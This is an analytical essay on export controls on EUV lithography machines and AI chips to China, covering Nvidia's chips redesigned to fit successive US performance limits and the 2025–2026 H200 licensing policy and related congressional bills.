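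### Why the ban on EUV machines held

The Netherlands has barred sales of EUV machines to China for more than six years. ASML was ready to ship them, and SMIC planned to develop a process for them with European laboratories. In early 2020, Dutch officials reportedly informally promised the Trump administration that they would block the sales, according to CSIS. The machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list, so the Dutch could refuse a licence. In 2026 TrendForce still described the ban as complete, while some immersion DUV machines needed only a licence.

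Reliance on a single supplier does not fully explain why the control on EUV machines worked. ASML is the only company that makes complete EUV machines, but it also makes most of the world's immersion DUV machines, and the control on those did not stop 7-nanometre production because it restricted one model while allowing a similar one. Restricting a wider range of products was not enough either. From December 2022, the United States had a policy of presumptively denying export licences for all American items going to YMTC. This hit the company hard at first, but within a year it was reportedly preparing to restart advanced production with Dutch, Japanese and Chinese tools and the American ones it already had.

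The EUV ban covered a whole class of machine that only one company supplied. No buyer could plausibly claim to need EUV for 28-nanometre chips, so officials never had to guess what a machine would be used for. The ban also came before the first delivery to China, so Chinese factories had nothing to stockpile or recycle.

A ban on immersion DUV machines would largely have the first two advantages, since ASML's only real competitor is Nikon of Japan. It would lack the third, because SMIC alone reportedly owned more than thirty of ASML's advanced immersion machines in 2023. Much of the ban's effect would therefore depend on maintenance. The bill as it stood in October would have stopped ASML from servicing machines in China as well as selling them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

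## AI chip performance limits and the chips redesigned to fit them

The American rules of 7 October 2022 limited sales to China of both finished AI chips and the machines for making them. Chips are easier to regulate in one respect, because officials can check a few numbers on the maker's data sheet, whereas with machines they have to guess what a factory will do with them. But makers can also design chips to fit the limits. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, went on to produce versions for China that fell just below three successive sets of limits.

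### The limits of October 2022

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up both directions.
- Its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

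The transfer rate mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. A chip that calculates quickly but transfers data slowly should be less useful for such training.

The transfer limit covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher rate. That wording seems to include chips sold with configurable speeds that buyers could adjust later, although CSIS writes that makers could use such chips to get round the limit. The limit did not count data moving between a chip and its memory, an omission that became important later.

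### Calculating total processing performance

BIS later named the second figure total processing performance, or TPP, and gave this formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

AI chips spend most of their time on multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is a multiplication followed by an addition. Industry convention counts this as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number the chip multiplies. Chips can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

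Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, the A100, can do 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992. Its successor, the H100, does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Makers also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but those speeds do not count towards TPP.

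The original rule was ambiguous about bit length, which it defined as the longest of any input or output. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so using the output length could double the score. Commenters complained that there were several ways to calculate the score, and in 2023 BIS resolved the ambiguity by counting only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

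The A100 was 4 percent above the processing limit and exactly at the transfer limit of 600 gigabytes per second, since it has twelve links to other chips that each carry 50 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. BIS seems to have based both limits on this one chip. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the control by reducing whichever figure it could more easily give up.

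### The A800 and H800

Nvidia made the A800 by limiting the transfer speed of the A100's links to 400 gigabytes per second and leaving its processing power intact. A company spokesperson said production began in the third quarter of 2022, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. Even if the spokesperson meant Nvidia's financial quarter, which runs to late October, production began within weeks of the rule and possibly before it.

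The H800, a version of the H100, had followed by March 2023. Sources disagree about its transfer rate, partly because the H100 came in more than one form. TechPowerUp (2023) gave 300 gigabytes per second, half the rate of the H100 plug-in card, and CSIS uses the same number. Nvidia lists 900 for the H100 module for large servers, and specifications for the matching H800 module usually give 400. Some lists halve these figures by counting transfers in only one direction, as Lockwood explains in his notes on Nvidia's links. By any of these counts, the H800 was well below 600 gigabytes per second.

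Slower links lengthen training, but engineers can arrange the work so chips exchange less data. BIS concluded within a year that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". By then Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported by Fierce Electronics.

### October 2023: tiers and density

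The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November, replaced the transfer rate with performance density. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. The table shows how the new limits applied to data-centre chips going to China.

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needed |
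|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Anything else | Anything else | Nothing under these limits |

BIS and other agencies had 25 days to decide whether a seller could go ahead without a licence for chips in the notice tiers. Sellers could not use this route for military buyers. Congress had created a similar process for computers in 1997.

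The density limit was meant to stop customers from buying many small chips in place of one large one. If a company divided the H100 design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, and the four together would match the H100. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, the same as the H100's, and it would still need a licence.

BIS made an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, to avoid restricting more and more ordinary products as technology improved. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt whatever their density, and those above it could be exported to China with advance notice.

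The 2023 rule covered the A800, the H800 and several other Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* lists the L40 and L40S data-centre chips and the RTX 4090, a top gaming card.

### The second round of redesigns

Three replacements appeared within weeks. On 9 November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia had samples of the H20, L20 and L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie had thought the rule closed every conceivable loophole. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090D, a slower version of its gaming card.

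The table below uses published speeds and die sizes. The L20 uses the AD102 die, according to Guru3D, and the L2 probably uses the AD104.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Closest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for comparison | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Far above all of them |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 (1.3% below) |
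| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 (2% below) |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 (3.5% below) |
| RTX 4090D | 588 | About 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800 (2% below) |

Each chip is just below a different limit. The three data-centre chips avoided even the notice tiers, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS before exporting them.

The H20 has the same large die as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that only 78 of the die's 144 blocks of processing cores are active. Cutting 41 percent of the H100's cores would alone have left a TPP of about 9,300, so Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining cores' AI arithmetic by about three-quarters. The die was much larger than the H20 needed, but the idle silicon still counted towards its area and so kept the density within the limit that BIS had introduced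 to catch chips that were too small.

The limits that applied to the RTX 4090D depended on how Nvidia marketed it. The chip uses the same type of die as the L20 and has about two and a half times the TPP. Its performance density would have put it in the strictest tier if Nvidia had sold it for data centres, but Nvidia sold it for games, so only the 4,800 TPP limit applied.

### Why a slow chip was worth buying

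It would take nearly seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100. But with the transfer limit gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the same transfer rate between chips as the H100, 900 gigabytes per second, which was more than twice the A800's rate. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 had, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. While the H20 was still a rumour, Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, noticed that the new limits left room for this combination.

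Memory speed, or bandwidth, determines how quickly a chip can run a trained model, a task called inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory. If the model has 70 billion of these numbers and each takes up one byte, the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token. An H100 could then write at most 48 tokens per second, and an H20 at most 57. The H20's 19 percent advantage in this example is close to the advantage of over 20 percent that Patel and colleagues reported.

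The advantage depends on how many answers the chip is writing at once. It can use each reading of the model for all of them, but it must do the arithmetic separately for each. In this example, the H20 would run out of processing power at around 37 simultaneous answers, and the H100 would overtake it at around 44. Long conversations help the H20 because the chip must also reread a separate record of each one. The H20 was much weaker for training, because training usually depends more on processing power, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) points out.

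Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025. It treats them as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, based on 8-bit processing speed. That implies China received roughly 1.5 million H20s and paid about $12,000 for each. If Epoch had compared memory bandwidth instead, the same chips would have been equivalent to about 1.75 million H100s, eight times as many. The second figure may better reflect the chips' value to a company that mainly wanted to run models.

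### The bandwidth limits of April 2025

BIS could have closed the gap when it clarified its chip rules in April 2024, but Nvidia's RTX 4090D and H20 both remained legal to export. Tom's Hardware at first expected the change to ban the 4090D, a gaming card, then corrected its article, *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'*.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Interconnect bandwidth is the chip-to-chip transfer rate, which BIS had stopped using as a control limit eighteen months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that AMD's MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's main American rival, also needed a licence.

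The government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which a separate rule from 2022 already restricted. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that this was happening. It said Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had installed H20s at a site where it trained a large model, and had probably broken the supercomputer rule by doing so. If so, the H20 was useful for some training as well, and BIS had been unable to enforce the supercomputer rule.

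Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. It recorded a $4.5 billion loss on unsold chips and purchase commitments, less than the $5.5 billion it had first expected (Nvidia, 2025).

By 28 May, seven weeks after the notice, Nvidia was planning another replacement. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) describes a design that replaced high-bandwidth memory with GDDR7, the slower type used in gaming cards. The chip, the RTX 6000D, has a memory bandwidth of about 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the export limit of 1,400 reported by Tom's Hardware.

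Nvidia's filing does not mention that limit, only the H20's own bandwidth, which is almost three times higher. The newer chip's memory speed is also uncertain, because Nvidia has not published full specifications. heise online's *Cat and mouse* had forecast 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes per second, the normal speed for that kind of memory. If both reports were right when they appeared, Nvidia slowed the memory down to fit the limit.

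The RTX 6000D sold poorly. A gaming card that traders sold on the Chinese grey market cost half as much and ran some models faster. China's government then told its biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, so it is hard to know how the 6000D would have sold without that order. The United States had already lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025.

### Weeks to redesign, a year or more to respond

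| Limits | Chip designed to fit | Time from limits to chip | Time from chip to next US limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800 | Weeks at most | About 12 months |
| October 2022 | H800 | 5 months | 7 months |
| October 2023 | H20 | Under 1 month (samples) | 17 months |
| April 2025 | RTX 6000D | 7 weeks (plans reported) | China blocked purchases first |

These intervals are not exactly comparable, because some chips became known while they were still samples or plans, and others only when they went on sale. For instance, samples of the H20 existed in November 2023, but Epoch dates its introduction to 2024. The difference in speed is still very large.

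Nvidia was fast because it did not have to design these chips from scratch. For the A800 and H20, it disabled or slowed parts of dies it was already making. It may also have known roughly what was coming, because BIS worked extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry, before it changed the processing limits in 2023. Consulting industry is a sensible way to write a technical rule, but it makes it difficult to surprise the companies the rule affects.

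BIS had to establish that a new chip was a problem, agree on a remedy with other departments and word it so that it didn't restrict too many harmless products. In the 2023 rule, BIS responded to comments on 78 topics. The April 2025 restriction avoided most of this work because the government could impose it by notifying the companies, yet it came seventeen months after the first reports of the H20. Officials had known about the chip for a long time by then, so most of the delay was in deciding to act.

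### When a weaker chip is what the rule intended

One could equally argue that the limits worked, because companies stopped selling their best chips to China and sold weaker ones instead. Nvidia said the A800 and H800 were "fully compliant with export control regulations", and nobody seems to have shown otherwise. CSIS links the 2022 limits to the "small yard" policy, which left American companies free to sell weaker chips.

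This defence is weak for the A800 and H800. BIS wanted to limit China's ability to train advanced models, and it later said these chips were nearly as good for that purpose as the ones it had restricted.

Matching one H100's processing power would have taken nearly seven H20s, which at $12,000 each would have cost about $80,000. An H100 costs roughly $25,000 in the smuggling cases that Epoch collected. The buyer would also have had to house, power and connect the additional chips. A laboratory could still train AI models on H20s, just as weapons laboratories in the 1990s could build clusters from ordinary computers, but it would pay more than three times as much for the same processing power.

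Whether the H20 defeated the rule depends on whether BIS meant to restrict running models (inference) as well as training them. The technical part of the 2023 rule is about training. But its stated reasons refer to China's "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment is mostly inference. On that reading, the H20 gave China a good part of what BIS wanted to withhold. Inference has also become more important since 2023, because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer and AI agents can run for hours.

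The RTX 6000D is perhaps the best example of a redesign that did little to undermine the policy. It had about a third of the H20's memory bandwidth, and demand for it was weak.

### Did smuggling replace redesign?

A common account is that the 2023 rule ended most legal circumvention and that smuggling replaced it. There is good evidence that smuggling grew. A think-tank study from late 2023, cited by Epoch AI, found that the volume was still fairly low but predicted larger operations. Epoch thinks the tighter limits of October 2023 and the H20 restriction of April 2025 both made smuggling more attractive.

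The claim about legal circumvention is harder to accept, given $18 billion of H20 sales. It is more plausible if the measure is processing power, since Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips through 2025 is three times its figure for the H20. But the H20s would have more total memory bandwidth than the smuggled chips even if every smuggled chip had been one of Nvidia's newest. The 2023 rule seems instead to have divided the market. Companies could buy chips for inference legally, while those that wanted the best chips for training had to smuggle them or rent them abroad.

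### Writing limits that are harder to game

In 2022 BIS required a licence only for chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia could keep all its processing power and slow only the links between chips. The simplest improvement is to require a licence for a chip that exceeds any one of several limits, so that the designer has to stay below all of them. The restriction of April 2025 worked more like this, because it added limits on memory and interconnect bandwidth to the existing limits on processing. The resulting chip was much less attractive.

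The disadvantage is that a limit on one feature can catch products that have nothing to do with AI. A network switch does very little arithmetic but passes huge amounts of data between computers. SemiAnalysis lists a commonly used switch at 25.6 terabits (3,200 gigabytes) per second, more than five times the 2022 transfer limit. BIS would have to write exemptions for such products, and companies can game exemptions too, as the RTX 4090D showed.

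Officials could also move the limits regularly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible, and that governments should monitor and renegotiate them. They are writing about international agreements on AI chips, but the point applies here too. It is less obvious which way the limits should move. A fixed limit becomes stricter over time relative to the best chips. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's processing power but less than 7 percent of the newer B200's (36,000 TPP). Gaming cards also get faster, and if a limit covers millions of ordinary products, manufacturers will press for increases, as computer makers did in the 1990s.

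In 2023, BIS required advance notice of chips near the limit, but the requirement did not cover the H20 because the notice tiers had precise lower limits of their own. BIS could require notice of every data-centre chip designed for China, whatever its performance, but notice is useful only if the government is prepared to object. Under such a rule, officials would have learned about the H20 before the first shipment, though they could already read about it in a newsletter in November 2023.

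None of these changes would stop a buyer from combining large numbers of weaker chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the export controls cannot themselves prevent this or detect chips that are diverted after sale. He examines proposals to build monitoring into the hardware, including meters that count a chip's calculations and stop the chip when a licence runs out. Such a meter could limit how much a customer computes, so the exact speed of each chip would matter less. However, he cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. It would also not affect the chips China already owns.

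The remaining option is for officials to decide case by case. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told a defence conference in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit and the new chip let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". This threat could work better than any formula, because chip designers can't know where the real limit is. But it also gives officials a lot of power over individual companies and makes it hard for honest ones to plan.

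In any case, she did not carry it out. Reports of the H20 were already public when she spoke, and the chip stayed legal for the rest of her time in office. The next administration restricted it sixteen months after her speech. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion as a result, about a quarter of what China had already spent on H20s.

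## How the H20 and H200 were allowed back into China

The April 2025 restriction on the H20 lasted about three months. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had promised to grant licences for the chip, and AMD expected the same for its similar MI308. Neither company had changed its product in the meantime. By December the administration had decided to allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20.

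### Fifteen percent, then twenty-five

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. At the rate Nvidia had been selling H20s before the restriction, that would have brought in about $700 million a quarter. The legal basis was weak, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law does not let the government charge for considering a licence application. The payment also did not reduce the danger the government had cited in April, that the chips could be used in Chinese supercomputer centres.

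H20 sales were low. The Chinese government discouraged companies from buying H20s that summer, saying the chips might have security flaws. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would remain banned. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping that autumn, and the rule implementing it followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

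The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. Unlike the H20, it keeps all of the H100's processing power.

| | H20 | H200 | AMD MI325X | Limit of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | About 20,800 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 6,500 |

The H200's advantage over the H20 depends on the job. With the same 70-billion-parameter language model as before, an H200 could write a single answer at up to about 69 tokens per second, against 57 for the H20. When serving many users at once, the H20 would run out of processing power at about 2,100 tokens per second in total, and the H200 at about 14,100. The H200's lead is similarly large in training. So in eight months, the administration had gone from restricting a chip that was mainly good for running models to allowing one that was good for both running and training them.

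### Limits written around two chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the new policy into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still needed a licence, but officials would now consider applications case by case. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which officials had presumed denial since 2023.

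The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips it covers, and its limits fit the MI325X closely. The MI325X's processing speed, as published by AMD, is within 1 percent of the limit, and its memory bandwidth is 8 percent below the bandwidth limit. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. Officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then written the limits to fit them, whereas in 2022 and 2023 BIS set the limits and Nvidia then designed chips to fit them.

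Nvidia could in theory still have designed a chip for China with a third more processing power than the H200 and stayed below the 21,000 limit. The rule's introduction prevents this by limiting the rule to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. The operative text does not repeat that condition, but its volume cap has much the same effect. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since the chip first went on sale. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

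This cap is probably the cleverest part of the rule, because a similar one would have blocked the A800, the H800 and the H20 without officials having to work out which of their features mattered. BIS left one ambiguity about how to measure it. In the rule's introduction, the cap applies to the number of chips, while in the regulation it applies to their combined TPP. The two methods give the same answer for a single model but could differ if an application covered several.

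Applicants also had to meet other conditions:

- The exports must not delay any American customer's order for the company's advanced chips, or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The chips must not go to military or weapons users, and such users must not get remote access to them. The applicant must list the buyer's intended cloud customers that are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.
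- A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers a model learns in training) to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must describe the physical security at the site.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

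Nvidia can easily certify how many H200s it has sold in America. It is much less likely to know whom a Chinese cloud company rents its chips to, and it has almost no chance of knowing where a model's weights go after training, since anyone with access can copy them. BIS promised to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thought appropriate.

The testing condition is odd, because nobody seems to have accused Nvidia of shipping faster chips than it declared. But it also brought the Treasury revenue. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally have no reason to send the chips to China through the United States. The new policy covered only exports from the United States, and the laboratory had to do its tests there, so every chip had to go there first and incurred a 25 percent tariff on arrival. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, which is presumably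 why the administration collected its 25 percent this way.

Oddly, the treatment of an application also depended on where the data centre was. Officials would consider a Chinese company's application for H200s case by case if the data centre was in Beijing. They would presume denial if the same company wanted the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, although American inspectors would probably find that site easier to visit.

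### Who wanted the change and who opposed it

Huang had argued publicly that the chip controls were a failure because they had caused Nvidia to lose most of its Chinese market to Huawei. When the H20 was allowed back in July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

Nvidia also lobbied Congress. In 2025 several senators wanted to add the GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove it, with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senator Jim Banks later told Huang at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. The January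 rule's condition about American orders closely resembles the GAIN AI Act, but it is a regulation, which BIS can drop whenever it likes.

Opposition came from both parties. Two weeks after the announcement, the Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren used a statutory power to demand the Commerce Department's records on the decision (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). At a House hearing in January, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the sales a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that witnesses at the hearing warned that American chips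 could help China overtake the United States in AI, though they did not think it was about to do so.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had already introduced a bill to give Congress a say over chip sales. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post claiming that the bill would handicap Trump. Mast replied that Sacks was free to recommend selling H200s to China, but that he himself was advising the president to do "the opposite", as Roll Call (2026) reported.

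Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the rule by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said he had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Requested, approved and delivered

Licensing records are normally confidential, but the law lets the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee release them, and Brian Mast did so on 19 November 2026. A BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 lists 3,444,160 chips requested and 879,868 approved, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the same totals in rounded form. The approvals came from 21 applications and cover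 December 2025 to May 2026.

Companies therefore got permission for about a quarter of what they requested. The volume cap may explain part of the gap, since approving every request would have required American customers to have received about 6.9 million of these chips. Some requests were also very ambitious, such as Nvidia's application on 19 December 2025, before the rule existed, to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone.

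EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the main approvals, and seven of them are for exactly 75,000 chips. This looks like an unpublished ceiling on each supplier's sales to each customer. Nvidia and AMD each had approved sales of that size to Tencent and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The other three were for Nvidia's sales to Alibaba and AMD's sales to the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video app Kuaishou.

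The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as Chinese military companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). He may be right, but the approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, because BIS has its own definition of a military user and a company on the Pentagon's list does not automatically meet it. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

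McGuire also described these chips as shipped, but the BIS tables mark them "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries came much later and were much smaller. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 and that none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
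| Requested | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Reportedly obtained by Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 each, for several companies | By November 2026 |

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which allowed H200 imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that companies had to keep most of the chips Washington had licensed for them outside the mainland. Hong Kong was convenient because China treats it as outside the mainland, but American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020, so the more lenient licensing policy applied there.

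On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, but said it had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after allegations about his private life that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing was also still holding up large imports, so the cause could have been in either Washington or Beijing. Huang was back as chief executive by early December.

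The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong doesn't match the others. If an H200 costs about $25,000, roughly the price of an H100 in the smuggling cases Epoch collected, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, which is consistent with about ten companies getting 10,000 each. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, and Nvidia has reported nothing close to that. The figure also exceeds the number of Nvidia chips approved, which was fewer than 580,000 because at least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. Later licences, or chips that Nvidia had moved but not yet counted as sold, might explain the difference. Otherwise the Hong Kong figure is too high.

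On the lower estimate, Nvidia had sold about a tenth of the approved chips by the time it stopped. If Chinese companies had received all the approved chips, they would have gained the processing power of at least 880,000 H100s, about four times what they got from all the H20s they imported before the April 2025 restriction.

### Erosion, or a policy of dependence?

The sequence shows most of the signs of political erosion. Nvidia lobbied for months, China raised chips in trade talks, and the US government took a cut of the proceeds. BIS also eased the controls quietly, by changing only how officials treated applications. In July 2026, Meeks complained that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip". He noted that BIS had not added a Chinese company to its list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia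 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

Defenders would call allowing these sales a reasoned policy. AI developers write their software for particular chips, and most of them use Nvidia's programming tools. Moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. As long as Chinese companies can buy good Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch, Huawei earns less to spend on its next design, and Washington can still cut off supply later. I think this argument deserves to be taken seriously, and it can be tested. If it is right, Chinese companies will buy fewer domestic chips when American ones are available.

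The evidence so far is mostly against the argument that selling Nvidia chips to China would hold back Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, and Huawei's shipments of AI chips grew anyway. An H200 would not necessarily replace a Chinese chip, because SMIC cannot make enough AI chips for all the designers competing for its capacity. Huawei can therefore sell the chips it gets whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and imported chips add to China's total. James reported that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026.

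Chinese companies still wanted the H200, since Nvidia and AMD would hardly have requested licences for 3.4 million chips without customers. Beijing's import limits could also support the theory that sales create dependence, because a government that saw no such risk would have let the chips in. But then the policy works only if Beijing doesn't notice its aim, which the commerce secretary had described in public. The terms of sale also worked against dependence. A 25 percent tariff raises the price of American chips relative to Huawei's, and a cap on volume leaves customers needing a second supplier.

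The January rule makes more sense as a return to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, under which the United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it wanted to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply, a far more modest goal than the largest possible lead. Selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell fits that goal. But the goal does not explain why the weaker H20 had been too dangerous to sell in April 2025, and BIS did not try to. Erosion seems the better description of how the policy changed, even if there is a coherent case for the result.

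### Putting the limits into law

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, the day Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 chips. The bill would have required the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). It was modelled on the review of foreign arms sales. Mast's committee approved the bill in January 2026, and in July Banks got a version into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

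Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a president who dislikes one provision has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Provisions are more vulnerable earlier, while leaders are negotiating the final text. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at that stage in 2025, and by September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the new chip provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

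This time the provisions survived. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, accepted them on 3 December, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

The final text came out on 8 December. As of 9 December neither chamber had voted on it. It contains three chip measures, one of which is the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips after export. The AI Overwatch Act would do two main things about sales to China:

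- It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.
- It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

The ban is the stronger of the two, because no official could waive it by changing a licensing policy. But it would only put into law the limit the administration had already set. The H200 could still be licensed, subject to the 30-day review. If the president signs the bill in December, the ban could lapse in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips will be about as old as the H200 is now and Nvidia could make the same case for selling them. The expiry date would at least avoid the problem with the 1997 computer law, which stayed in force long after its speed limits stopped making sense.

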